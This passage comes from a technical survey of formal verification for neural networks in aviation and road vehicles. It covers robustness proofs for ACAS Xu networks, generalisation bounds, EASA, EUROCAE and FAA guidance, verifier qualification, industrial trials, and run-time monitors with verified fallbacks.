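The value of g is positive if some output lies outside its limits. For the ramp function at X = 0.5, the box runs from 0.475 to 0.525. With output limits of 0.45 and 0.55, the largest g is −0.025, so the function passes.

This covers one neighbourhood, but developers can cover the whole operating range of a five-input network with such boxes, much as Julian and Kochenderfer checked every cell of an encounter. Agreement with the reference model is useful only to the extent that the model is accurate, so EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, expects developers to record how accurate it is.

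The usual alternative to a proof is a statistical guarantee. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's average error on its training data and its average error on new data. One classical bound in EASA's guidance is

√((d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the flexibility of the type of model and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If d were 13,000, roughly the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, a gap below 0.01 would require about 1.6 billion examples. EASA considers such bounds often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

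Even a tight statistical bound on generalisation error covers only the average error, so it allows a rare but severe error that a proof would exclude. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents work at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace on bounding generalisation error with formal methods instead of statistics.

DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, already explains how developers of ordinary software can use formal analysis to meet some of the standard's objectives. Collins Aerospace's *Case Introduction* (2019) suggests that formal methods can replace some but not all testing.

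### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

EASA's concept paper on machine learning lists objectives for developers and possible ways to meet them. Issue 02, from March 2024, mentions formal methods under two objectives that directly concern neural network verification.

Objective LM-13 requires developers to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for this purpose but adds that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. It also suggests a more modest use, in which a mixed-integer solver could search for inputs that cause the network to make errors, and developers could add those inputs to the training data.

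The limitation still applies to large image networks but no longer to networks with five inputs. A verifier can now prove φ1 for these smaller networks within seconds, and φ1 allows every value of both angles.

Under objective IMP-06, developers must show that preparing the trained network for the aircraft has not damaged its properties. This preparation may change the file format, the number format or the order of operations. EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary for this. Running the same test data through both versions shows only that they agree at those points. A verifier could instead check the following claim for the trained network f and the installed version f′:

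for every x in X, |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε.

This is a query about two networks. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it, but it is one of the harder kinds for current tools, so EASA's firmest expectation is one that verifiers are less able to check.

The concept paper is guidance, which EASA is turning into rules step by step. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA gave Asian and Pacific authorities a summary of its recent work that listed only the first proposal (EASA, 2026).

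The summary also lists a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

### The joint standard and the FAA

EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their 2025 presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the publication target, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to address. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

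The first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. It sets objectives, so a developer could offer a proof as evidence. Ducoffe connects the stability check above with how the draft treats robustness.

The limit to level C could matter more for collision avoidance than anything in the standard about proofs. A wrong advisory can contribute to the loss of an aircraft, so an authority might well assign such a network to level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at those levels either. A complete proof would not change this, because the restriction applies to every network at those levels, whatever the evidence for it.

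The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap on AI safety contains no detailed certification rules. The FAA wants to begin with frozen models in low-risk uses and to keep existing methods where they are adequate.

The FAA also objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model, because the agency would rather evaluate the model they install. In meetings with industry, it has named characteristics that developers should measure, such as precision, expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes). Proofs suit this approach fairly well, because a verifier examines the finished weights, however they were trained, and can guarantee a limit on sensitivity over a region of inputs. But the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues does not indicate that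 the FAA requires a proof.

One project shows what the FAA has accepted so far. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a slower algorithm. Its assurance level is D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this kind of evidence could show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper.

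Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that networks of this kind cannot be certified for aircraft unless they "can be exhaustively verified to be safe". The altitude network's approval suggests this is too strict for low-risk advice, but it may still be a fair prediction for collision avoidance, where there is no comparable approval to judge by.

### Qualifying the verifier

An authority that accepts a proof also relies on the program that produced it. In aviation, a tool whose output developers use without checking needs qualification, meaning documented evidence that it is fit for its purpose. EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools in its 2026 summary. Such a tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. Otherwise, the required level depends on the risk.

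An engineer can easily check a neural network verifier's "violated" answer by replaying the counterexample. Relying on a "holds" answer requires either a qualified verifier or a certificate that a qualified checker confirms. The certificate looks more practical, because a checker can stay small and unchanged for years, whereas the leading verifiers gain new features every year and several have returned false proofs. The developers would still need to show that the certificate describes the network on the aircraft.

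EASA requires developers to analyze the differences between the computer used for training and the one used for verifying the installed model, unless they verify all the model's properties on the target platform. It also states that onboard graphics processors need guidance that does not yet exist. An ACAS Xu network avoids that difficulty because it is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

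### Industrial trials

The trial that involved a regulator most directly is a joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises. The study, published in April 2023, looked at a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, so that ground staff can plan maintenance. It used formal and statistical methods to examine the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

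Collins also contributed a remaining-life estimator to VNN-COMP as a benchmark. The requirements for such a network are easier to state than those for a network that takes images as input. For example, the predicted life should not increase when a vibration reading that indicates wear rises, a property called monotonicity.

EASA concludes from the study that formal methods can help meet key objectives in its guidance, but the tools need to scale better and apply to more kinds of network. The study is useful evidence that a regulator will consider such proofs, but weaker evidence about flight safety, because a mistaken estimate would go first to a maintenance team on the ground.

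According to EASA, its MLEAP research project, which began in May 2022, drew on this study and had three test cases: drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection for maintenance. EASA plans to use the project's final report in its rulemaking and in its work with EUROCAE.

In a separate trial funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, engineers used Marabou on a network that computes flight plans for avoiding collisions. They analysed encounters such as head-on approaches and overtaking, and tested robustness. For the main property, they looked for conditions under which the network could take the aircraft from enough horizontal separation to too little.

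If no such transition exists, the aircraft can never lose separation, however long the encounter lasts. If one does exist, the aircraft may still be safe, because real encounters may never reach the state where it begins. Horizontal distance is √(x² + y²), which is not linear, so the engineers had to transform the requirement into linear constraints before a solver could use it. One general method is to replace the circle around the other aircraft with a polygon that contains it.

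The network in this trial was trained with reinforcement learning, so the first issue of ED-324 would not cover it. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for such networks.

### Road vehicles with few inputs

In the European Union, an authority approves each type of road vehicle before sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own compliance. For road vehicles, as for aircraft, verification is practical if a controller has few inputs and the requirement is easy to write as inequalities.

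An adaptive cruise controller, for example, takes the gap to the car in front and the two cars' speeds, and outputs an acceleration. A designer might require it to brake at 2 metres per second squared or more whenever the gap is at most 20 metres and the car in front is at least 5 metres per second slower. Both the condition and the requirement are linear, so any of the verifiers described earlier can accept the query.

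Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of a benchmark of this type at VNN-COMP 2026, although rounding probably determined the result for at least one of them.

Extending the proof to a whole drive is also easier than for turning aircraft. If the car in front keeps its speed w, then after a short time t under acceleration a the new speed and gap are

v′ = v + a·t,

gap′ = gap + (w − v)·t − a·t²/2.

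Both formulas are linear in v, w, the gap and a. The controller's output is a continuous command, so the lattice methods for linear systems apply. The safe gap is harder to express because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A designer can replace the curve with straight lines that never underestimate the safe gap, though this forbids a few safe situations.

A vehicle can have many sensor readings and still be simple to describe. For example, suppose a robot measures its distance to the walls with laser beams and does not rotate. If a wall stands at x = 10 metres, a beam pointing straight at it measures 10 − x, and a beam at 60 degrees to the first measures (10 − x)/cos 60°, or 2(10 − x). As long as each beam keeps hitting the same flat wall, every reading is a linear function of the robot's position.

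In 2019, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry verified a robot whose ReLU network steers using distance readings. They divided the floor plan into regions in which each beam hits a fixed wall. Within one region, the sensor and the network together form a piecewise-linear function of position, even if the network takes dozens of readings. A solver can determine which regions the robot could enter next. The method depends on an accurate map with flat walls, and a person walking through the room would invalidate the formulas that relate position to readings.

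### Why cameras are harder

No comparable formula relates a street scene to the pixels of a camera image. To state the property "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the network detects one", someone would have to define the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that set as inequalities, and a program that could recognise its members would already solve the problem the network is meant to solve.

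Proving robustness around individual photographs does not require the definition, but it covers very little. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 0.1) stands in front of a light wall (brightness 0.9). If she moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels along her outline change by 0.8. A box that allows a change of 0.8 in every pixel also contains a picture of the bare wall, for which "pedestrian" is the wrong answer. Any box small enough to exclude that picture also excludes the sideways step.

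A generative model offers a partial solution. This is a second network, G, that turns a short description of a scene into an image. The description might consist of the pedestrian's position s and a few numbers z for clothing and light. If N is the perception network, a verifier can examine the combination N(G(s, z)) and try to prove that

for every s and z in their ranges, N(G(s, z)) reports a pedestrian.

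The input region is now a small box with perhaps five dimensions instead of 150,528, and the requirement has a clear meaning. But the network is larger, and a deep network can be hard to verify even when it has few inputs.

The proof also rests on the assumption that G can produce every image that matters. If nobody in G's training photographs carried an umbrella, G may not generate pedestrians with umbrellas, and the proof would not cover them. G may also produce unrealistic images, so a counterexample might not correspond to anything a camera could see.

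Developers can relax the assumption by proving the property for every image within a small distance of a generated one. They can then measure how many real photographs fall within that distance. This would combine a proof about the generated images with a statistical estimate of how well they represent the road.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Some engineers avoid having to prove anything about the network by adding a run-time monitor, a simple program that checks each command from the network and switches to a verified fallback controller when the command could be dangerous. Only the monitor and the fallback need a proof, so developers can replace or retrain the network without repeating the proof.

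For cruise control, both parts can be simple. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second behind another at 20, and either can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 75 metres to stop and the front car needs 33, so a gap of 42 metres is enough if the rear car brakes immediately. If the monitor acts every 0.1 seconds and the network may accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared until the next check, the required gap rises to 46 metres. The monitor lets the network drive while the gap is larger than this and applies full braking otherwise. This argument holds for a network of any size, as long as the measurements are correct and the brakes work as assumed.

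Regulators are interested in run-time assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors and formal methods among the techniques being studied for showing compliance in Europe. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk and recommends further research on real-time monitoring. Engineers have also flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

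The approach needs a fallback that is safe when it takes over, and an aircraft may not have one. A car can usually brake, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight, and continuing straight ahead may be the worst choice. To decide whether an advisory is still safe, the monitor would have to predict the rest of the encounter, which is most of what a collision-avoidance system does. The original ACAS Xu table could serve as a fallback, but its size was the reason for developing the networks.

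A monitor can also miss the same hazards as the network. If it detects pedestrians only through the camera network, it cannot respond to one that the network misses, so it needs an independent source of information, such as radar. A fallback that takes over too often creates new risks, for example when a car brakes hard on a motorway for no visible reason. A proof about the network can show in advance that certain situations will never trigger the monitor.

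For networks with few inputs, developers can combine the two approaches. They divide the input range into boxes and try to prove for each one that the network's advice is acceptable. On the aircraft, the system uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeded and the corresponding part of the table everywhere else. The monitor then only has to find which box contains the current situation. The networks that Irfan and colleagues checked agreed with their table at almost all the sampled points, so the stored part could be small. But a single counterexample means the system must use the table for the whole box, so the memory saved depends on how many boxes contain counterexamples.
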